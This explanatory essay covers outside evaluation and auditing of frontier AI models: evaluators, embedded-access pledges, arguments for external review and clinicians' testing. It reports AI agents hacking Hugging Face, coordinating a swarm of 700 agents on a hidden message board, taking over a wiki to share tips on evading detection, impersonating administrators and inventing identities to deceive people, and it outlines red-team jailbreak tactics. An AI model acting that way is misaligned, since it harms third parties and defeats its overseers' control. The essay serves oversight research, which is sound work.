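# Outside evaluators and varied expertise in auditing frontier AI models, from training to release and after

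## What does it mean for outsiders to audit an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and decide when to release them. Each developer runs its own tests to learn what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's safety work. News reports and political agreements often call all of this "auditing", although the activities differ widely in what they can reveal.

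### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red teaming means trying to make a model or its safeguards fail in order to find weaknesses. An audit is an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the public does not have.

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and claims that it gives a beginner no real help in making a biological weapon. An evaluator would give the model a fixed set of problems, perhaps a few hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses, and compare its score with those of earlier models and trained virologists. Another team could repeat the measurement. A red team would work without a fixed list. Its members would reword a request the model had refused, split it into innocent-looking steps, pose as vaccine researchers, and continue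 until something got through or time ran out. A single success would prove a weakness, but failing to find one in two weeks would prove little. An auditor would examine the support for the developer's claim, checking whether the version on sale is the one that was tested, whether the filter against dangerous requests runs on every product, who can switch it off, and whether all of this matches the company's written policy. If the filter is missing from one product, the developer could fail the audit even though its model did well in the evaluation and withstood the red team.

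Red teaming and evaluations also differ in the work they require. A red teamer may spend ten hours with a model, whereas specialists may spend thousands of hours building a suite of evaluations before the model exists. Evaluations have also become harder to interpret. OpenAI explained in May 2026 that current models use tools and work through many steps inside a surrounding set-up, the "harness", which can change how well they keep track of information or recover from mistakes. A score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and readers need to know which claim the test could support.

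A checkpoint is a version of a model saved during training, which lets people test the model before it is finished. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring what it does. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and their results. In the card for an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI reported that neither of the models covered reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The company ran its capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, to find the upper limit, and its safety tests at the lowest setting, which is closest to how most people use the product.

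### Who the outsiders are

Independent research organisations have done much of the best-known work. The non-profit METR tests how far models can act on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. The UK government also tests models through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as does the US government through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

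Commercial firms include Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and the consultancy Accenture, which works on AI evaluation through its subsidiary Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Government and commercial testers sometimes do much the same job. For example, OpenAI has described cyber evaluations by UK AISI and by Irregular in which its models reached the public internet. UK AISI had allowed internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions, while Irregular had intended its tests to be isolated.

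Academics often take part alongside other groups. In early 2024, Google gave outside testers from universities, civil society and business several weeks with a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had black-box access, meaning they could see the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings, and they could turn its safety filters down or off. Some worked on it full time and others for one to three days a week. Developers also hire individual subject experts, such as biologists, for their knowledge of their own field rather than of AI.

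Other researchers test public products uninvited. METR lists fifteen model reports and marks three of them "no company involvement", all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. A company cannot stop such work by withholding an invitation, and the researchers can also uncover what it has not disclosed. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers found OpenAI had kept quiet about an episode in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips on evading restrictions and detection.

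### What a developer asks them to do

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside assessments into independent evaluations, reviews of its methods, and probing by subject experts.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own finding. Such teams tested GPT-5 on long unsupervised tasks, scheming and deception, planning laboratory work, and cyberattacks. Teams working on biology and cybersecurity received the model both with and without its safeguards, because a refusal can hide what a model can do. Several other teams could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which may contain the only evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose.

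A methods review suits an experiment that outsiders cannot easily run. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Its own staff tried to retrain the model to a dangerous level of capability in biology or cybersecurity, to find out whether a malicious user could do so. Few organisations outside the large developers have the computing infrastructure for this experiment, so OpenAI shared its procedure and results with outside assessors over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt.

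In the third kind of work, subject experts use the model on tasks from their own field. OpenAI gave a panel of experts "helpful-only" versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which answer any request, however harmful. The experts worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish and scored how useful the guidance would be to experts like themselves and to a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards, because the experts judge what the model can contribute.

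The methods review comes closest to an audit because the outside assessors examine the company's evidence as well as the model. But OpenAI chose the question, and the assessors looked at one experiment rather than at how the company runs its safety work.

### From testing a model to auditing a company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing more demandingly, as a third party rigorously verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have "deep, secure access to non-public information." The paper notes that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a company's tests or whether it withheld a bad result.

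Brundage and colleagues argue for looking beyond the model mainly because risk also depends on the hardware it runs on and on the people and rules that govern its use. A model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer, and perfect test scores don't show whether a thief could copy it from the developer's servers. They call it an "abstraction error" to treat a test of one part as an assessment of the whole. They want auditing as a whole to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want findings to expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold, since a developer may change a model within days of the audit.

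Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. They place the best current practice at level 1, recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They have a stake in auditing, since Miles Brundage heads an institute devoted to AI verification and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, all of which do this kind of work. That is a reason for some caution about their call for more auditing, but less so about their definition.

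METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went further than a model test but was not a full audit. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 report on the risks of its models, along with extensive other non-public data. METR reviewed only the section on AI that speeds up AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A benchmark score could not have settled that disagreement, which concerns whether Anthropic interpreted its own evidence correctly.

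An embedded evaluator is an external evaluator who works inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. As Anthropic describes the role, embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about its use and speak directly to staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Embedding describes where evaluators work and what they can see, whether they are running evaluations, attacking safeguards or carrying out an audit.

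### From the first tests of GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

The history of outside audits is short. The first entry on METR's list, dated 17 March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Claude, which the group tested in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic. METR was then called ARC Evals and was a team within the Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit. It did not present the work as an audit because its staff were under non-disclosure agreements and lacked the access they needed for a proper evaluation.

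By 2024 critics complained that developers barely used outside evaluators. As far as they could tell, METR had received no special access since the first half of 2023. At first they found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model before release, by Google DeepMind with UK AISI, but they had missed Google's outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro. METR's list partly supports the complaint, since it has no entry between March 2023 and August 2024. The developers had practical objections. Anthropic reported that working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from Anthropic, and Jack Clark, one of its founders, thought testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out.

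The entries become more frequent from August 2024 and include GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had helped it check key risks. It gave third-party assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidate. That seems to have been better than the usual arrangement. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release.

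In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had, on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a widely used online repository of AI models and software. Amodei cited the incident on 12 September when he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of other developers. Nolan reported that the evaluators would permanently have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" that month. Within a week, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cited public statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The signatories welcomed these statements but asked for guarantees, including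 editorial control for the evaluators and protection against retaliation.

Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Microsoft was not among the signatories, despite Nadella's statement.

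### Who tests whom in December 2026

Anthropic has gone furthest towards the September pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It also works with Accenture and with SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, and it was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the target of the July attack.

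On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations chosen for narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside the company, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. Transluce will spend six weeks, from early December, assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

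Whether all four count as embedded evaluators is debatable. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the arrangement looks much like contract work. He still welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it. OpenAI replied to such criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

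Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that all six companies in the White House accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

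## Why not leave the testing to the company's own team?

The six companies in the White House accord already test their own models, and their employees probably know those models better than outsiders do. The three main arguments for bringing in outsiders anyway rest on different premises, so a reader can reject one and still accept the others.

### The pressure to release

A developer earns money from a model only when customers can use it, and every week of delay helps its competitors. Test results often fall close to a threshold the company has set for itself. Someone then has to decide what they mean, and people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them. So even honest staff will sometimes clear a model that someone with no stake in its release would have held back.

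Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can answer at least 70% of questions about dangerous viruses, and it tests each model on 200 of them. A model that would average 72% over many such tests should get the safeguards, but by chance alone it will score below 70% about one time in four. If the first score is 70% or higher, the staff may suspect faulty questions and try a fresh set, and then a third. Over three attempts, the model will score below 70% at least once more than half the time. The staff could defend each retest, since test questions often do contain faults. An outside evaluator who set the questions and the number of attempts in advance would remove most of the staff's freedom to retest.

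Brundage and colleagues rely partly on this argument when they point to the poor record, in other industries, of companies "checking their own homework."

But a developer also has strong reasons to find problems early. A dangerous model can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Companies sometimes publish conclusions that hurt them. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misaligned models are those that pursue goals their developer did not intend. An engineer at the company who sees a model misbehaving in training can also stop the run that afternoon, while an outsider has to persuade someone else to stop it.

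Speed is a good reason to keep an internal team, but it has little to do with who should interpret a borderline score. A better argument for leaving the testing to the developer is that it fears disaster, but that fear covers only the damage the company would have to pay for. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, most of the harm would fall on people who had never been the company's customers.

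### Shared assumptions

Even a developer with nothing to sell would face a second problem in testing its own model. Testers can look only for failures that someone has thought of, and the people who built a model choose tests based on the same understanding of how it works that guided its design. A mistake in that understanding can therefore affect both the model and the tests.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI developers, gives examples of what a fresh reviewer might question. Companies often measure hacking ability with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. A reviewer would ask whether these exercises measure real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. A test of knowledge about pathogens might also measure either the ability to make a weapon or only a general grasp of microbiology. Running either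 test again with more computing power would not show which ability it measures.

A company's own team knows the model best and can do more with it. They know what data went into it and how earlier versions failed, and they can retrain it to check a suspicion. Outsiders often depend on them for this information. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a staff member, all provided by Anthropic, and ran only a small number of tests itself. A developer could also get a second opinion internally by asking a team that had no part in building the model to attack it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document that METR later reviewed, includes a section in which the company's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment of misalignment risk.

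Internal reviewers like these can catch many mistakes. But colleagues usually learn the same methods and read the same internal documents, and a model trained by the company is an odd choice of reviewer for someone who distrusts the company's assumptions. Outsiders who use the same benchmarks and come from the same small research community may also have the same blind spots, which is a reason to recruit people with different kinds of expertise.

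### Claims the public cannot check

The third argument would hold even if the developer were honest and its tests were perfect. Much of the evidence for a safety claim is confidential, often for good reason, since it may include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Readers outside the company therefore see the conclusion without most of the evidence. They can't tell from the conclusion whether the company was careful, because a careless one would publish the same reassuring claim.

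Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that a model is safe. If careful and careless companies would both announce that the risk is low, the announcement leaves those odds unchanged. Now suppose an outside reviewer examines the company's private evidence and endorses its claim. If such reviewers endorse nine in ten sound claims and three in ten unsound ones, the endorsement triples the odds to 12 to 1, raising the probability that the model is safe from 80% to 92%. If the reviewer endorsed every claim, the odds would stay at 4 to 1. By this argument, honest companies gain the most from an outside check, because they have no other way to distinguish themselves.

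In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report mildly reassuring, because Anthropic had revealed many things it could have withheld, but only if "we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

A developer could publish more so that anyone could check its claims. Brundage and colleagues think this cannot fully solve the problem, because some details should stay confidential and others mean little to non-experts. They compare auditors to accountants who see a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors can use.

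A harder objection is that insiders leak less. Every outside organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target, and evaluators are usually much smaller than the companies they test. METR (2026) reported two security incidents in the first half of the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill with it. In May, others probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Outside tests can also go wrong. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how AI agents invented human identities during a UK AISI security evaluation and used them to try to deceive people.

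These are real drawbacks, and they grow with the amount of material that leaves the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their networks. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. That would reduce the risk of theft, but the public would have to rely on the auditor's word. Outside review always shifts some of the public's trust from the developer to the reviewer, so it helps only to the extent that the reviewer is competent and free to disagree with the developer.

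### A complement to internal testing

The Frontier Model Forum accepts much of this case. It says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but cannot replace it, and lists three uses for them. Outsiders can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can use their own methods to test whether a conclusion holds. They can also supply skills and staff that the developer lacks.

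According to the Forum, people who confirm a result by repeating the test from its written instructions sometimes find that the original team made an error in carrying it out, or that small changes in a question's wording alter the score. Reviewers who read the whole safety argument may notice that the developer has treated a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, or has assumed that attackers will not try simple techniques. The Forum also notes that repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that a model's answers vary from run to run, so two honest teams may get different results. It adds that few organisations can do the work well, and that their findings are hard to compare without technical standards.

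None of the three arguments implies that insiders should stop testing. The disagreement is over who decides when an outsider is necessary. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors when and as deeply as they judge useful, and a narrow check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. But developers usually measure that distance with their own tests. If commercial pressure or a shared assumption has distorted those tests, the company may decide against an outside check that it needed.

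### What the Boeing 737 MAX shows

People who distrust self-assessment often cite the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, a system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. MCAS read only one sensor at a time, so one fault was enough to trigger it.

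The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was responsible for certifying Boeing's aircraft, but it delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the arrangement and published its findings in September 2020. It obtained an internal survey from 2016, when certification was under way, in which 39% of the responding employees in this role reported potential undue pressure, consistent with the argument about release.

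The committee's findings also include a clear example of a shared assumption. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and respond within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing kept the assumption and did not tell the FAA about the result. An FAA engineer who knew about it could have challenged the analysis without running any new tests.

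So the case supports outside review, but it also shows how weak such review can be. The FAA had full legal authority, yet it missed the danger because it depended on the company to tell it where to look. Better information did not always lead it to act, either. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and it let the aircraft keep flying. An AI evaluator who reads only what the developer hands over is in much the same position and has less power than the FAA.

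The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways. Aviation engineers have agreed definitions of a catastrophic failure and of how rare it must be, whereas nobody has an accepted figure for how often a model may deceive its users. An aircraft's design stays largely fixed after certification, and the manufacturer needs approval for important changes, whereas a developer can alter a model within days of a test. Crashes are also public, and after these two crashes investigators could demand documents. An AI agent that misbehaves inside a company may leave evidence that only the company can see, which makes the argument about private claims stronger for AI. The MAX is also only one case, which people remember because it went so badly. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades, during which flying became much safer. The MAX shows that internal checks sometimes fail because of pressure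 and shared assumptions, but not how often.

### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

In AI, the most instructive case is METR's review of one section of a report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. The section, on automated research, deals with the danger that AI will speed up AI research until models improve faster than people can make them safe.

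Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. First, the company must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than, say, faster growth in computing power. Anthropic had updated the threshold since its previous risk report.

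In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." SiliconANGLE quoted the company as saying it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Readers could not tell from the public wording whether the true factor was 1.3 or 1.9.

The private version was more revealing. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions, drawing on METR's account. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used the private data to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

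In its review, published on 5 November, METR judged that the risk was low and that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger.

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, because it matched the company's central estimate and Anthropic had a reason to think that estimate was too high. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study published the same day, estimated a factor of about two for October, and most of its authors would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. With that much uncertainty, "not yet" and "plausibly already" are both fair descriptions of the evidence, and Anthropic published the one that was more comfortable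 for it.

We would expect this from the argument about release pressure, although a single choice of words cannot prove a motive. The case more strongly supports the argument about private claims. METR spotted the difference by reading a document that the public could not see, not by running a new experiment. Without an outsider who had that access, the public would have had only the first description.

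In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the acceleration of AI research hugely important but was not surprised by METR's findings on it, which he thought consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for some time. He noted that an Anthropic system card had given an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. In early November, Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the redacted evidence, believes that Anthropic had already crossed it. An attentive reader could therefore have guessed the general trend without METR, but not the private estimate or the company's own view that it might already have passed 2.

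### Other corrections, and a confirmation

METR had found more serious faults in the previous edition. In its May review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the claim that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that people answering such surveys are poor judges of how much AI helps them. It also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no".

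METR's objection to the argument as a whole matters more than the miscount. Anthropic had considered what would happen if a model could fully automate research, but had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate the work well before then. The argument about shared assumptions predicts this kind of gap, since no amount of care with the survey would have revealed it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the model was safe. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

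After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports a separate inquiry by two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026) read both reports and discussed them in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. He credited OpenAI with one important new fact and some sensible plans for improvement, but found that its report mostly confirmed what people already knew.

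The outsiders' account was far more alarming. According to Mowshowitz's summary, about 1,200 agents had found an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them had joined the attack. Each set aside its own task to help the others. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and set up their own hierarchy. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, concluded that the field lacks good ways to understand or oversee such swarms. Safety staff who check each agent separately could easily miss a plan that many agents share.

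Even this inquiry depended on the company under investigation. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the team used an estimated $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services to analyse the material, and warned that this could weaken its findings. An AI system used to read the records may overlook what a similar system did.

The researchers who exposed the takeover of the German wiki worked from public traces, so they did not depend on OpenAI. They found that the agents had also posed as one of the site's administrators. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for months. If so, the researchers corrected the public record but not the company's own understanding. They could do this only because the agents had acted outside the company's systems, where other people could see them.

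In other cases the outsiders agreed with the company. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR had more access than in any of its earlier evaluations, and it agreed with the assessment in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such agreement still has some value to the public. As the arithmetic above shows, it is informative if the reviewer would have objected to a bad argument, and METR's review the following May is evidence that METR would have.

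Developers also report failures themselves. Anthropic itself disclosed what The Next Web considered the most serious item in the August 2026 report. For eleven months, the company had failed to run its biological weapons filters on 133 million chats by its contractors. The disclosure strengthens the case for internal review, although the time the gap lasted weakens it. An outsider testing the ordinary public product would probably have missed the gap too, because it affected contractors.

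### Why the cases do not give a success rate

We can't tell from these cases how often an outside review changes something important, because nobody knows how many reviews they come from. Four corrections would be more impressive in ten reviews than in two hundred. Reviews that find nothing get little attention, so the known cases probably make outsiders look more useful than they are.

The public record may also omit some of what outside reviewers find. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But under such terms, a developer could block a damaging review or quietly correct a mistake before anyone else heard of it. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal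 report, so they could detect bad reasoning more easily than missing facts.

The sample is also narrow. METR or its staff produced most of these reviews, and all of them concern Anthropic or OpenAI, which agreed to be examined. Developers that refuse may have worse problems, or they may have ordinary ones and be more reluctant to let outsiders in. And the cases don't compare outsiders with internal teams, who presumably correct many mistakes in drafts that the public never sees. When an outsider finds an error in a published report, the internal team missed that one but may have caught many others.

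A fair comparison would require an experiment. A developer could plant known faults in several models and in their safety reports, then give the same material to an internal team and an outside team, with equal time and access. Counting the faults each team found, and those only one team found, would show how much the outside team added. The experiment would reveal little about how pressure to release affects testing, because no one's revenue would depend on the result.

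## Which kinds of expertise and background should take part?

When two teams search the same model separately, the overlap between their lists of flaws gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If only a few do, the lake probably holds many more fish than have been caught. A second team with the same training as the first is likely to find many of the same flaws, so it adds fewer new ones, and the large overlap can make the number of missed flaws look smaller than it is.

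### Estimating what both teams missed

As an illustration, an internal team finds 40 flaws in a model and an outside team finds 30, of which 12 are also on the internal list. The outsiders therefore found 12 of the insiders' 40 flaws, or 30%. If the searches are independent, so that a flaw the insiders found is no easier for the outsiders to find than any other, the outsiders probably found about 30% of all the flaws in the model. Their 30 flaws would then be 30% of the total, which makes the total about 100:

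40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 of the estimated 100 unfound. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small. The teams could have got the same result by chance if the true total were anywhere from about 65 to 130.

The bigger problem is that the formula assumes the two teams' findings are independent. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, but software engineers can recognise only 50 of them because the others concern medicine, foreign languages or the customs of people the engineers have never met. Two teams of engineers find 40 and 30 of those 50 flaws, and about 24 appear on both lists. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 flaws and conclude that four are left, when there are 54, because the formula leaves out flaws that neither team could recognise.

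Suppose two teams of engineers review the same conversations, find mostly the same flaws, and estimate that few remain. If engineers tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, that estimate is too low, and a third team of engineers would only make everyone more confident in it. A doctor who read the same conversations and found mostly new flaws would show that the estimate was wrong.

The estimate can also be too high. Engineers and doctors look in different places, so they may find only three of the same flaws instead of 12. The formula would then give a total of 400, even though the small overlap may only reflect how they divided the work. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, such as whether a trick that works in both Thai and Malay counts once or twice. And the formula gives a rude reply the same weight as a working recipe for a weapon. The estimate is therefore better for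 exposing false confidence than for certifying that a model has few flaws left.

### Telling real danger from the appearance of it

A red teamer can often get a model to write what look like instructions for growing a virus without knowing whether they would work. A virologist might find that 45 out of 50 such answers contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment, so a report by the red teamer alone would exaggerate the danger. But the virologist may not know how to get past a model's refusals, and might report that the model is harmless after asking it only straightforward questions. They need to work together, or the virologist needs a version of the model that does not refuse.

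The biology experts on OpenAI's panel, who had such a version, distinguished answers that materially helped with particular steps from those that only summarised the subject. This required laboratory experience, because people without it can find a fluent summary as impressive as a usable protocol.

Security specialists can test a model's code directly by running it against a practice network to see whether it breaks in. Nobody can responsibly test instructions for a dangerous pathogen by following them, so evaluations in biology depend much more on expert judgment. That judgment can be unreliable, because someone who has handled viruses for twenty years may have forgotten what a beginner finds hard.

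### What clinicians notice

People in distress often talk about it indirectly. Mpathic, a company that tests AI systems with clinicians' help, had 50 clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), the six models tested generally handled explicit statements of risk better than ambiguous ones. Mpathic also tested conversations about eating disorders. The warning signs in these can look like dieting, discipline or an interest in fitness, so an engineer writing test questions might well see a request for a stricter diet as healthy.

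Some dangers develop slowly. Psychologists and psychiatrists at the City University of New York and King's College London invented a user called Lee, who starts casually curious about whether the world is a simulation and becomes delusional over 116 turns. IBTimes UK reports that when Lee described suicide as a form of transcendence, xAI's Grok encouraged him, while Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs. Single questions could not have shown how each model behaved after a hundred turns of going along with him.

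In August 2026 Transluce published a much larger evaluation, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Over 30 clinical experts helped define 14 behaviours to look for. The effect on people in crisis is well understood for half of these behaviours and less clear for the rest. Automated judges scored the conversations, and Transluce checked the judges partly against human labels.

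The newer models did much better than the older ones and almost never endorsed suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining failures tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide.

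Axios' *Study* (2026) points out that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support and then write their suicide note anyway. A clinician would reject that reply even though it would pass a simple automated check for a crisis line number.

Transluce's percentages do not show how often these failures happen in real life, because it designed many of its invented users as difficult cases. It tried to make them realistic by using anonymous patterns from real chats, which OpenAI and Anthropic provided without sharing the chats themselves. Both companies and Google DeepMind also let it compare the apps that most people use with the developer interface that most evaluators test. The apps showed banners pointing to help, but the models were otherwise not generally safer there.

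A model may improve greatly on older ones and still fall short of what a clinic would accept. Transluce found that newer models connect people with human support more often than older ones did. But Sentio's *Original Research* (2026), from a California programme that trains family therapists, concludes that none of six major models met basic clinical safety standards in high-risk situations. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

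Doctors have found similar problems in answers about physical illness. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a study led by Rachel Draelos, in which 16 physicians graded four models' answers to 222 questions of the kind patients ask. They rated 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's as problematic, and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. Few patients could have graded the answers themselves, because they were asking about things they did not know.

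Clinicians can also point out what a test omits. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a benchmark the company built with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. It notes that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, although people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone they care about. Because these experts worked on the developer's own project, they contributed outside knowledge but did not make the evaluation independent.

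### Safeguards in other languages

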